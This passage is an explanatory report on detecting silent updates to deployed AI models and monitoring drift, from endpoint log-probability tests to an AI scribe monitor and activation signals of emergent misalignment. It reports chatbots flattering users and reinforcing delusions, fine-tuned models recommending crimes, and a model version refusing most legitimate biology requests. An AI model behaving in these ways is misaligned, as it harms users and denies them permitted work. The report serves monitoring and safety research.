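Customers' software reaches a model through an endpoint, an address to which the provider gives a name. Some names always refer to one fixed version, while others are aliases for whichever version the provider currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. All nine providers in its survey offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each alias stood for.

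Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested one such alias, "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI describes as pointing to the GPT-5 version then in use in ChatGPT. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who is easily drawn into strange ideas. The conversations started from 14 opening messages, mostly about conspiracy theories or experiences that suggest mania or psychosis, and each ran for 20 turns. Graders looked for four harmful behaviours in the replies (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and referring the user to help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and averaged the totals per turn.

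For comparison, Kirgis and colleagues used results from the benchmark Spiral-Bench for the same 14 openings and the same endpoint name, dating from mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch. In those results, harmful behaviours outscored protective ones by about ten to one. In early October the ratio was roughly the reverse. The endpoint for the older GPT-4o gave similar results both times, so a difference in testing is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

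The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction because GPT-5 itself graded the conversations for this comparison. When two research assistants graded the October conversations, protective behaviours averaged 5.05 per turn and harmful ones 1.95, a ratio of 2.6 to one. GPT-5 had become safer, but a customer who rejected it in August because of these tests would have been relying on outdated results by October. It is just as possible to trust a model that has become more harmful since it was tested.

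The same study casts doubt on testing a chatbot through its endpoint at all. Human graders gave GPT-4o a score of 12.70 for harmful behaviour through the endpoint and 7.40 in the ChatGPT app, where it referred users to help about 40 times as often. The app has its own system prompt and filters, and someone who tests only the endpoint will not notice when those change.

Conversations like these are slow to run and grade. The assistants copied messages into ChatGPT by hand, and their scores agreed only moderately. This method is practical a few times a year but not every hour.

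### Comparing answers without grading them

A customer can check whether a model has changed without grading its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts and calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if both sets came from the same model. The sets can come from one endpoint on two dates, or from an endpoint and a trusted copy of the model.

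To compare two answers, they count the positions at which both have the same token, a word or piece of a word. Call that count $k$. If $y_1, y_2$ are two old answers to a prompt and $y'_1, y'_2$ two new ones, the difference between the sets is

$$E[k(y_1, y_2)] + E[k(y'_1, y'_2)] - 2E[k(y_1, y'_1)]$$

where $E$ means the average over many such pairs. Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new ones also match at 12, and an old and a new one match at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the model has not changed, all three averages are equal apart from noise, and the result is close to zero.

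With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the kinds of alteration and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included hidden watermarks and quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Eleven differed, and each check cost less than a dollar.

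The test could also detect that a Llama model had been fine-tuned on computer code from the way the model continued Wikipedia passages. Training on one subject had changed the model's answers about others, so a test's prompts do not have to cover the subject that changed.

### Sending the letter "x"

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, took this idea as far as it would go, to a prompt of one letter and a reply of one token. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a probability, and some providers will return the logarithms of the highest ones. Their method has five steps:

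1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of these.
2. Repeat the request several times. The figures vary slightly even when the model has not changed, because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests and may use different hardware.
3. Average each token's log-probability over all the requests. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
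4. Do the same on a later date. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences.
5. Pool the requests from both dates, split them at random into two groups and calculate the difference again. Repeat this many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one.

With $n$ tokens, and $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ as the averages for token $i$ on the two dates, step 4 gives

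$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

An invented example with three tokens:

| First token of the reply | First date | Second date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| "X" | −1.40 | −1.31 | 0.09 |
| "Hello" | −2.30 | −2.45 | 0.15 |

Here $S$ is 0.12. If only two of 1,000 random splits reach 0.12, chance is a poor explanation, and the customer can conclude that something changed. Step 5 is a permutation test, which needs no assumption about how the noise is distributed because the random splits show how large a difference noise alone produces.

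A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most alterations affect all of a model's weights and so shift almost every prediction a little. You usually couldn't see such a shift in the text of a reply, but you can measure it directly in a log-probability. Longer prompts improved detection only slightly.

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some copies, deleted a fraction of the weights in others and added random noise to the rest. They rated each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score when comparing the original with an altered copy than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

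| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The clear advantage is lower cost. The margins of error for the first two methods overlap widely, so their difference in AUC could be chance. The 14 cents pays for one request an hour, so comparing ten requests with ten others takes ten hours of data on each side.

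The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It was much weaker at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. In one of the models, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step. This is a serious gap because many companies use LoRA to save money.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 were to models with published weights, and none were found on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes are therefore unconfirmed.

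The live monitoring was also far less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning would be unlikely to change them that much, so the absence of alarms at OpenAI does not rule out small updates.

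### When the provider returns no probabilities

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log-probabilities. For the others, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) look for "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing a token. If the scores of the top two tokens differ by $\Delta$ and the temperature is $T$, the model chooses the leading one with probability

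$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

In a perfect tie, $p$ is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small update then puts one token ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises to 50.25%, and distinguishing that from a tie would take about 160,000 answers. At a temperature of 0.001, $p$ rises to 99.995%, and a few answers are enough. Prompts with a clear winner are useless at low temperature, because the model gives the same token before and after a small update.

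Rounding the scores makes exact ties more common, and the noise from shared processing can tip a near-tie either way. To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues sent short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one border input within 1,000 prompts on 73% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

They then recorded 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later collected three more answers to each. Using several inputs makes false alarms less likely. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two tokens will give the same token three times in a row for a quarter of inputs, but for all five only about once in a thousand checks.

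On a similar set of altered models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best other method that also used only text reached 0.61 at that price. In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public record confirmed one of these changes, showing that on 29 January 2026 the company had started answering requests for one Mistral model with a larger one.

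### Changed, but not necessarily worse

These statistical tests all look for any difference, so an alarm doesn't show whether the change affects safety. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raised an alarm in December 2025 about a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider. In the log-probability study, one of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a change in how text was divided into tokens.

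The size of the difference is little help in judging whether a change is harmful. Replacing the hardware can shift every output probability a little, while a few steps of harmful LoRA fine-tuning may shift them less. The probabilities can also shift as much when a model gets better at refusing dangerous requests as when it gets worse.

The test can also miss harmful changes. A change in a frozen model's users or memory does not affect its reply to "x", because the test request contains neither the users' questions nor the stored notes. If a provider switched off a separate program that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, the service would become much less safe. The test would miss this too, because the program would not have blocked "x" in the first place.

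Seven of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey published numerical safety measurements in their safety reports, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the report. Such a check is technically feasible for the model itself. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check that the version is identical to one tested earlier.

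### Using the alarm to start a safety evaluation

Chauvin and colleagues propose log-probability tracking as a cheap first check that triggers a closer investigation. Suppose a full safety evaluation of one endpoint costs $5,000. Running it every week would cost $260,000 a year. Suspected changes averaged 0.86 per endpoint per year in the live monitoring, so running the evaluation only after an alarm would cost about $4,300 a year. Four scheduled evaluations a year would add $20,000 and might find problems that never set off the alarm.

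*RefusalBench* (2026) shows what the evaluation adds. It ran each of 141 prompts about biological research five times on three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. A sensitive change detector would almost certainly have raised an alarm at both updates, since each brought a new model. But versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused almost exactly the same requests. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompts changed in the opposite direction. The refusal rate for legitimate requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. The rate for risky requests was already 100% and could not rise, but a harder set might have revealed some benefit.

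The two updates would have set off alarms that looked alike, but for a company that serves biologists, the first needed no action and the second was a serious loss.

An evaluation after an alarm should cover the company's particular risks. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that tests grouped by type of risk can reveal losses that an overall score hides. They suggest blocking an update until it passes, which works only if the company can choose when to update. If the company calls the model through an alias, the new version is already answering users when the alarm sounds, so the company needs a fallback, such as another provider or a fixed older version. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests, which allows comparison with earlier versions, and on a fresh set, which can expose failures that the permanent set does not cover.

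A trigger is also useless on an endpoint whose behaviour never stabilises. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues followed one open model, Kimi K2, at several providers. Nearly every check at DeepInfra raised an alarm, while none did at Moonshot, the model's developer. A DeepInfra customer would have had to run the safety evaluation constantly or ignore the alarms.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers share the work. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, and a smaller drift in its answers would require updated documentation. Providers would also have to disclose any change to a system prompt, filter or other component within a fixed period. This disclosure rule would cover the blocking program that cannot be tested with the letter "x". The proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and providers could tune their models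 to behave well on a known set of test questions.

Outside testing may also breach a contract. Six of the nine providers ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and benchmarking was one of the concerns, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for testing done in good faith for research or public oversight.

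### Yesterday or a fixed date

The live log-probability monitoring compared each run of 24 hourly readings with the previous 24, in effect comparing each day with the day before. Like a comparison of consecutive versions, this catches a sudden switch but can miss a series of small updates. If the log-probabilities moved steadily by 0.02 a day, every daily comparison would stay far below the limit of 1, whereas a comparison with the first day would pass it after 50 days. The second part of the alarm rule makes slow drift even harder to detect, because a steady daily change soon becomes part of the recent average.

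Slow movement of this kind is hard to recognise afterwards. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that one measure of how the order of the options affected its answers moved by 0.091 over seven weeks. Nobody can tell from the total whether this happened gradually or overnight. The study had also tested the model's highest reasoning setting about two weeks after the others, so part of any difference between settings could have come from the passage of time.

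Comparing new answers with those from a fixed date also lets weak evidence build up. Leshin and colleagues' monitor sends 800 short requests at each check, compares the answers with a fixed baseline and combines the evidence from all the checks so far. In their laboratory trials, it detected a switch to a new or quantized model at the next check. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, no single check gave strong enough evidence to raise the alarm, but the combined evidence did after 18 hourly checks.

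After each alarm, however, the monitor adopts the latest answers as its new baseline. If a provider made ten small changes, the customer could get ten alarms without measuring how far the model had moved in total. With border inputs, once an update breaks a tie, the model may give the same token through many later updates. The customer then has to find new border inputs and can no longer compare the model's answers with those from the original date.

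A customer can avoid both problems by keeping the old readings and comparing each new one with the previous reading and with the one from the day of the last full safety evaluation. The first comparison helps date a sudden change. The second shows whether the model has changed since the company last had evidence that it was safe, even if each day's change was too small to notice.

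## Watching a hospital's AI note-taker with a controlled false-alarm rate

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects before signing. Every patient visit therefore gives the hospital a draft and a corrected note to compare, whereas outside testers have to send a model their own questions. On 25 February 2026, the company behind the scribe in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) updated its model to improve rheumatology notes, but gave no details. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used the doctors' corrections to test whether software could detect the update without anyone choosing in advance what to look for.

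### Narrow and broad measures

A hospital could count how often doctors correct a medication in the scribe's notes. That count would quickly reveal a rise in medication errors, but it would not change if the scribe began leaving out follow-up instructions.

The broad alternative is to compare whole texts. A language model can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The hospital could then track how far each new note lies from the average note. This covers almost any change but makes each one harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues used embeddings of 384 numbers. Suppose these numbers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a change moves just one of them by 1. If a monitor follows only that number, the shift is one standard deviation. If it adds up the squares of all 384, the total has a standard deviation of about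 28 and rises by 1 on average, a shift of only 0.04 standard deviations.

A person reading the notes would probably notice after a few days that the drafts had become shorter, and would then check the length of new ones. Standard false-alarm calculations don't allow for choosing a measure after seeing the data, because anyone who searches old data for a pattern will find one by chance. Zhou and colleagues let the measure change, but test each choice only on notes that arrive later.

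### Betting on the next note

The method is a betting game with imaginary money. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo set out the general theory in *E-detectors* (2022). For each new note, the software goes through four steps:

1. Using earlier notes only, it estimates when the text changed and trains a classifier to tell the notes before that date from those after it. The classifier gives any note a score from 0 to 1, and a high score means that the note looks like the later ones.
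2. It takes the new note's score, $s_t$, and subtracts $c_t$, the average score of a calibration set, which consists of notes from before any change. The difference is the return, $r_t$.
3. It adds one unit of money to its wealth and bets a fraction $\lambda_t$ of the total. A positive return increases the wealth and a negative one reduces it.
4. It raises an alarm if the wealth $M_t$ has reached $1/\alpha$, a limit that the hospital chooses.

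In symbols,

$$r_t = s_t - c_t, \qquad M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

The method adds a new unit at each step because nobody knows when a change will come, and a single stake from the first day might have shrunk to almost nothing by then. Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda_t$ to 0.5, so one note can never reduce the wealth by more than half.

In this invented example, the alarm limit is 20 and the scribe changes just before note 4:

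| Note | Its score | Calibration average | Return $r_t$ | Multiplier | Wealth $M_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 1.10 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 1.20 | 4.79 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.50 | 1.25 | 7.23 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 7.82 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.50 | 1.25 | 11.03 |
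| 8 | 0.95 | 0.35 | +0.60 | 1.30 | 15.63 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.35 | +0.60 | 1.30 | 21.62 |

The calibration average falls because the classifier gets better at separating old notes from new ones. The alarm comes at note 9, the sixth since the change.

### Why the limit controls false alarms

If nothing has changed, the new note comes from the same source as the calibration notes. The return then averages zero, however clever or foolish the guess, and the expected wealth after the next note is

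$$E[M_t \mid \text{past}] = 1 + M_{t-1}$$

On average the wealth rises only by the unit that the software adds at each step. If $\tau$ is the number of notes up to the alarm, the average wealth at the alarm therefore equals the average of $\tau$. The wealth at that moment is at least $1/\alpha$, so

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \le E[M_\tau] = E[\tau]$$

and $E[\tau]$ is the average run length. A limit of 300 means at least 300 notes between false alarms on average.

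Raising the limit delays detection only slightly, as with CUSUM. Suppose the wealth is 10 when the scribe changes, and every return after that is 0.3. The wealth reaches 300 after 21 notes and 3,000 after 37, so a hospital can make false alarms ten times rarer by waiting 16 more notes to detect the change.

The average can still hide early false alarms, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. A detector that raised a false alarm on the first note half the time, and otherwise ran for 600 notes, would also average about 300. For a closely related betting detector, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves a stricter guarantee, that the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ observations is at most $m$ divided by the alarm limit. With an alarm limit of 300, the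 chance of a false alarm in the first 30 notes is at most 10%.

The argument also assumes that the hospital knows the exact average score of unchanged notes. In practice, the hospital estimates this from the calibration set, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds in the limit as the set grows. They also simulated unchanged streams with calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 examples. The average run length fell short of the target only with 10 examples and a target of 10,000. They used 30 examples in all their other experiments.

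Thirty is encouragingly few for a hospital that has just installed a scribe, but these results average over many calibration sets, and the hospital has only one. In one of the simulations the scores had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the average of 30 scores has a standard error of 0.04. If the hospital's set scored 0.04 too low under a fixed classifier, each bet would earn 2% on average even if nothing had changed. The average wealth would then pass 300 after about 98 notes.

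The classifier must also never be trained on the calibration notes. If it were, it would learn to give those notes low scores, new notes would look different by comparison, and the software would win money even though nothing had changed.

### Questions proposed by a language model

A classifier can work directly on embeddings, but an alarm then comes without an explanation. Zhou and colleagues therefore also had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for questions that a person could understand:

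1. The model lists key phrases for each past note.
2. A clustering program groups the phrases into topics, and a statistical search finds the date at which a few topics changed most in frequency.
3. The model reads those topics and proposes yes/no questions, such as "Does the edit remove unnecessary, redundant, or irrelevant content?"
4. The model answers each question for every past note, one note and one question at a time. A second search picks up to four questions whose answers changed most, and the classifier uses those answers.

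A badly chosen question slows detection but does not cause extra false alarms, because the model chooses it from past notes and the return on the next note still averages zero if nothing has changed. Changes in how the model answers could cause them, however. If the provider of GPT-4.1 mini silently replaced the model, its answers might change while the scribe's notes stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues leave this risk to future work. A hospital could reduce it by having the model answer the questions for the calibration notes again on the same day as for the new note. The median cost was $13.59 per test stream of scribe notes.

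### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues compared monitors that learn what to look for with fixed ones on three datasets. They created the changes in the restaurant reviews and bird photographs themselves, by altering how often a feature appeared:

| Data | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Questions, then the combination |
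| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | The combination, then questions |
| Scribe notes | The update of 25 February 2026 | The combination and embeddings |

The combined monitor averages the wealth of the embedding monitor and the question monitor. This keeps the false-alarm guarantee because an average of such detectors is also a valid detector.

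One fixed monitor measured each item's distance from the average, and others measured its similarity to a change described beforehand. On the scribe notes, every learning monitor was substantially faster than all the fixed ones. On the reviews, even a fixed monitor given a description of the true change was slow, probably because a phrase about ambiance poorly represents how real reviews mention it. The question monitor was slightly slower than an ideal one built from the actual difference between old and new reviews.

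The delay in these rankings is the average number of items between the change and the alarm. Each stream of scribe notes had 150 notes after the update, and a monitor that never raised an alarm counted as having a delay of 150 notes. The comparison therefore understates how slow the worst monitors were.

Questions performed worse on the scribe notes because the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts, which is easy to detect with embeddings. UCSF's AI operations team still found the question monitor more useful because it suggested what had changed. Across 18 test streams, 46 of the 72 final questions were about unneeded content, and the average share of notes with a yes answer fell from 79% to 60%. Rheumatologists likewise reported better structure and less clutter.

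The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The share of yes answers rose from 54% to 74% on whether the doctor had corrected inaccurate information, such as medication orders, but fell from 59% to 43% on whether the draft had missing or incorrect details of medication or treatment. The rheumatologists thought that medication details had become more precise. Settling the matter would require comparing drafts with what patients and doctors actually said.

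### Notes that depend on one another

The false-alarm guarantee requires independent observations and a stable period before the change, and the theory describes a single abrupt change. The scribe experiment came close to meeting these conditions because Zhou and colleagues built each stream by drawing notes from two pools, one for the 60 days before the update and one for the 60 days after. Drawing from a pool breaks up any trend or weekly pattern within it. They measured false alarms on reviews and photographs, but not on scribe notes.

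Many betting detectors assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information. In a real clinic, one doctor's notes come in runs, patients return, and doctors learn how the scribe behaves. Xie argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured what can happen when it fails. Their betting monitor tracked the errors of a program that corrected forecasts of electricity use, traffic and weather. On data without any artificial faults, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, though its guarantee allowed about 7. On independent artificial data, the same alarm code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Detectors of the type Zhou and colleagues use did no better. With a limit of 10,000, one of them raised a median of 320 alarms per run, against an expected one to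 five.

Some of those alarms may have been correct, because real data do change. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, and it raised false alarms in all 60 runs. Consecutive scores were extremely dependent because each covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the score before. Clinical notes overlap far less, so a hospital should not expect false alarms that often. It can measure its own rate by running the monitor on several months of old notes from a period with no known update, kept in their original order.

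False alarms can also do damage when software acts on them. In Han and Qu's study, each alarm triggered a response meant to help the forecasting program adapt to change. On artificial data that did shift, the program adapted more slowly with the monitor than without it. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms made the largest error about twelve times worse than without the monitor.

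*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a betting monitor to four classifiers that flag unsafe text. On test streams without a change, the monitor's false-alarm rate was at most 1% for each classifier. The paper reports this as a measurement rather than a guarantee, because the monitor reuses one fixed reference set, which the proof does not cover.

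### Seasons and slow changes

Seasonal variation violates both independence and stability. If a clinic collects its calibration notes in February and sees different complaints in August, the monitor will correctly detect a change in the notes, even though the scribe may not have changed. Calibration notes from a whole year would represent the average season, but notes from any one summer would still resemble one another. If summer notes scored 0.1 above the yearly average, each bet would earn 5% on average, and the monitor would probably raise an alarm long before autumn.

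Xie suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on the past. A hospital might predict each week's scores from the calendar and recent weeks, then monitor the prediction errors. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) developed betting monitors that can adapt to some shifts. The hospital then has to decide which changes count as normal, and a seasonal model fitted to a single year may fit a slow decline as part of the seasonal pattern.

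The guarantee still holds for a gradual change if the notes were stable before it began, but detection takes longer. Suppose the wealth starts at 10, the alarm limit is 300 and the return rises by 0.002 with each note. Even with a good classifier from the start, the alarm comes after about 60 notes, compared with 21 for a sudden change to a return of 0.3. If the return rises ten times more slowly, the alarm comes after about 140 notes. That alarm would be weak evidence of a change, because without one the wealth would on average go from 10 to 300 in 290 notes.

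The software's search for a single date makes the real delay longer because it labels every note after that date as "new", including many that have hardly changed. These notes dilute the examples the classifier learns from. The fixed calibration set keeps later drift out of the baseline, but not drift that began before the hospital collected the set.

Xie advises that, after an alarm, old guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt for the new conditions. Rebuilding them at UCSF would have meant collecting new calibration notes after 25 February, when nobody could yet be sure that the updated scribe's behaviour had stabilised.

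### Late outcomes and treated patients

Doctors' corrections are available as soon as they sign the note, but many medical outcomes take much longer to appear. The 300 notes in UCSF's earlier pool amount to five a day, so a detector that needs 21 notes would raise an alarm after about four days. If it instead used data on patient harm that arrived 30 days after each note, the alarm would come after about 34 days, and the scribe would have drafted another 150 notes in the meantime. Without automatic monitoring, hospitals may take longer still to notice a problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that clinicians often check models by hand and only sporadically.

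Treatment can also change the outcome a model predicted. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines this problem and applies its monitoring method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Suppose the calculator correctly gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk, and a drug halves it. If doctors treat 20 of them, about 54 will be sick. Once the doctors trust the calculator and treat 80, about 36 will be sick. A monitor that compared predictions with outcomes would record a growing error, although the calculator was as accurate as before and more useful. Counting only untreated patients does not fully solve this, because doctors probably skip the drug for people who seem less likely to need it.

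Whether a monitor detects drift also depends on which indicator it tracks. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research that followed models predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models still ranked patients correctly by risk, but the probabilities they gave no longer matched how often the injury occurred, so a monitor that tracked only the ranking would have raised no alarm.

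Corrections to a scribe's drafts also depend on doctors' behaviour. If doctors come to trust the scribe and read its drafts less carefully, they will correct less, and the scribe will appear to have improved.

### When an AI model does the checking

Hospitals produce too many notes for doctors to review them all, so some use a second AI model, or judge, to grade the AI note-taker's work. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The paper cites a test of eight judge designs, which were good at spotting added or altered facts but little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. A note-taker that slowly began to omit more facts could therefore keep a steady score.

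The judge may drift too. In an audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They recommend having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled, because a change in those scores means the judge has changed. They also recommend that clinicians review new notes, including a random sample of those the judge passed, and propose using a CUSUM chart to track how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. If disagreement rises while the scores on the fixed set hold steady, the hospital should check whether the scribe or the mix of patients has changed.

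### What regulators ask for in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no specific rules yet for monitoring generative AI in medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October, but stressed that the paper was neither draft nor final guidance. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards, and how manufacturers can detect updates to models they obtain from other companies. Covington notes that the paper leaves open which AI functions count as medical devices, so an AI note-taker might fall outside the FDA's oversight.

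In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) suggests monitoring through repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs, and checks for declining performance. Current quality rules require manufacturers to verify a product again after release if its design changes, but Lenz points out that generative AI can drift without a design change.

The EU's AI Act formally requires more. Its Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse data on those systems throughout their lifetime, according to a guide by Standard Intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, dropped a binding template for monitoring plans so that providers could adapt the plans to their own organisations. The European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

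The same amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It is debatable whether the monitoring duty in Article 72 also moved, but the later date seems more plausible, because the postponed sections of the Act include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to say whom the duty binds. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* instead treats the duty as binding for such products since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only three sections and Article 72 is not in them.

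Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older scribe that the Act does not require anyone to monitor, even if its notes gradually got worse as the clinic's patients changed.

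## Measuring drift inside a model during harmful fine-tuning

A hospital sees only what its AI scribe writes, but a developer who fine-tunes a model can also read its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If these activations shifted before the answers did, developers would get advance warning, much as vibration sensors can detect damage in a bearing months before it fails. Researchers have looked for such a warning by deliberately training models to misbehave and recording both their activations and their answers.

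### Narrow training, broad harm

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not cause it, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to write flawed code.

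OpenAI researchers found the same effect with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

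How often this happens depends on the questions and the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues reported 20% misaligned answers on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models, training on insecure code consistently misaligned only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, while training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12.

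### An internal signal at 5% bad data

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many "features", few of which are active at once. They compared about two million features before and after the harmful training. One that became much more active is normally active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. This "toxic persona" feature helps to cause the misaligned behaviour, since adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them.

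They then trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a similar claim for CANARY, another internal detector, that training data with less than 7.5% harmful examples has no visible effect on a model's output.

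This is good evidence that measuring a model's internals can be more sensitive than testing its answers. But each mixture produced a separate finished model, so the experiment measures the early warning as a difference in the share of bad data, not in time. If a company retrained its model every month and the share of bad health advice rose by two percentage points each time, the feature could rise ten months before the answers changed. Within a single run on entirely bad data, it might rise only a few training steps before they did. Wang and colleagues also identified the feature after producing misaligned models to study, which a developer facing an unknown problem could not do.

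### Seven directions and 115 ordinary questions

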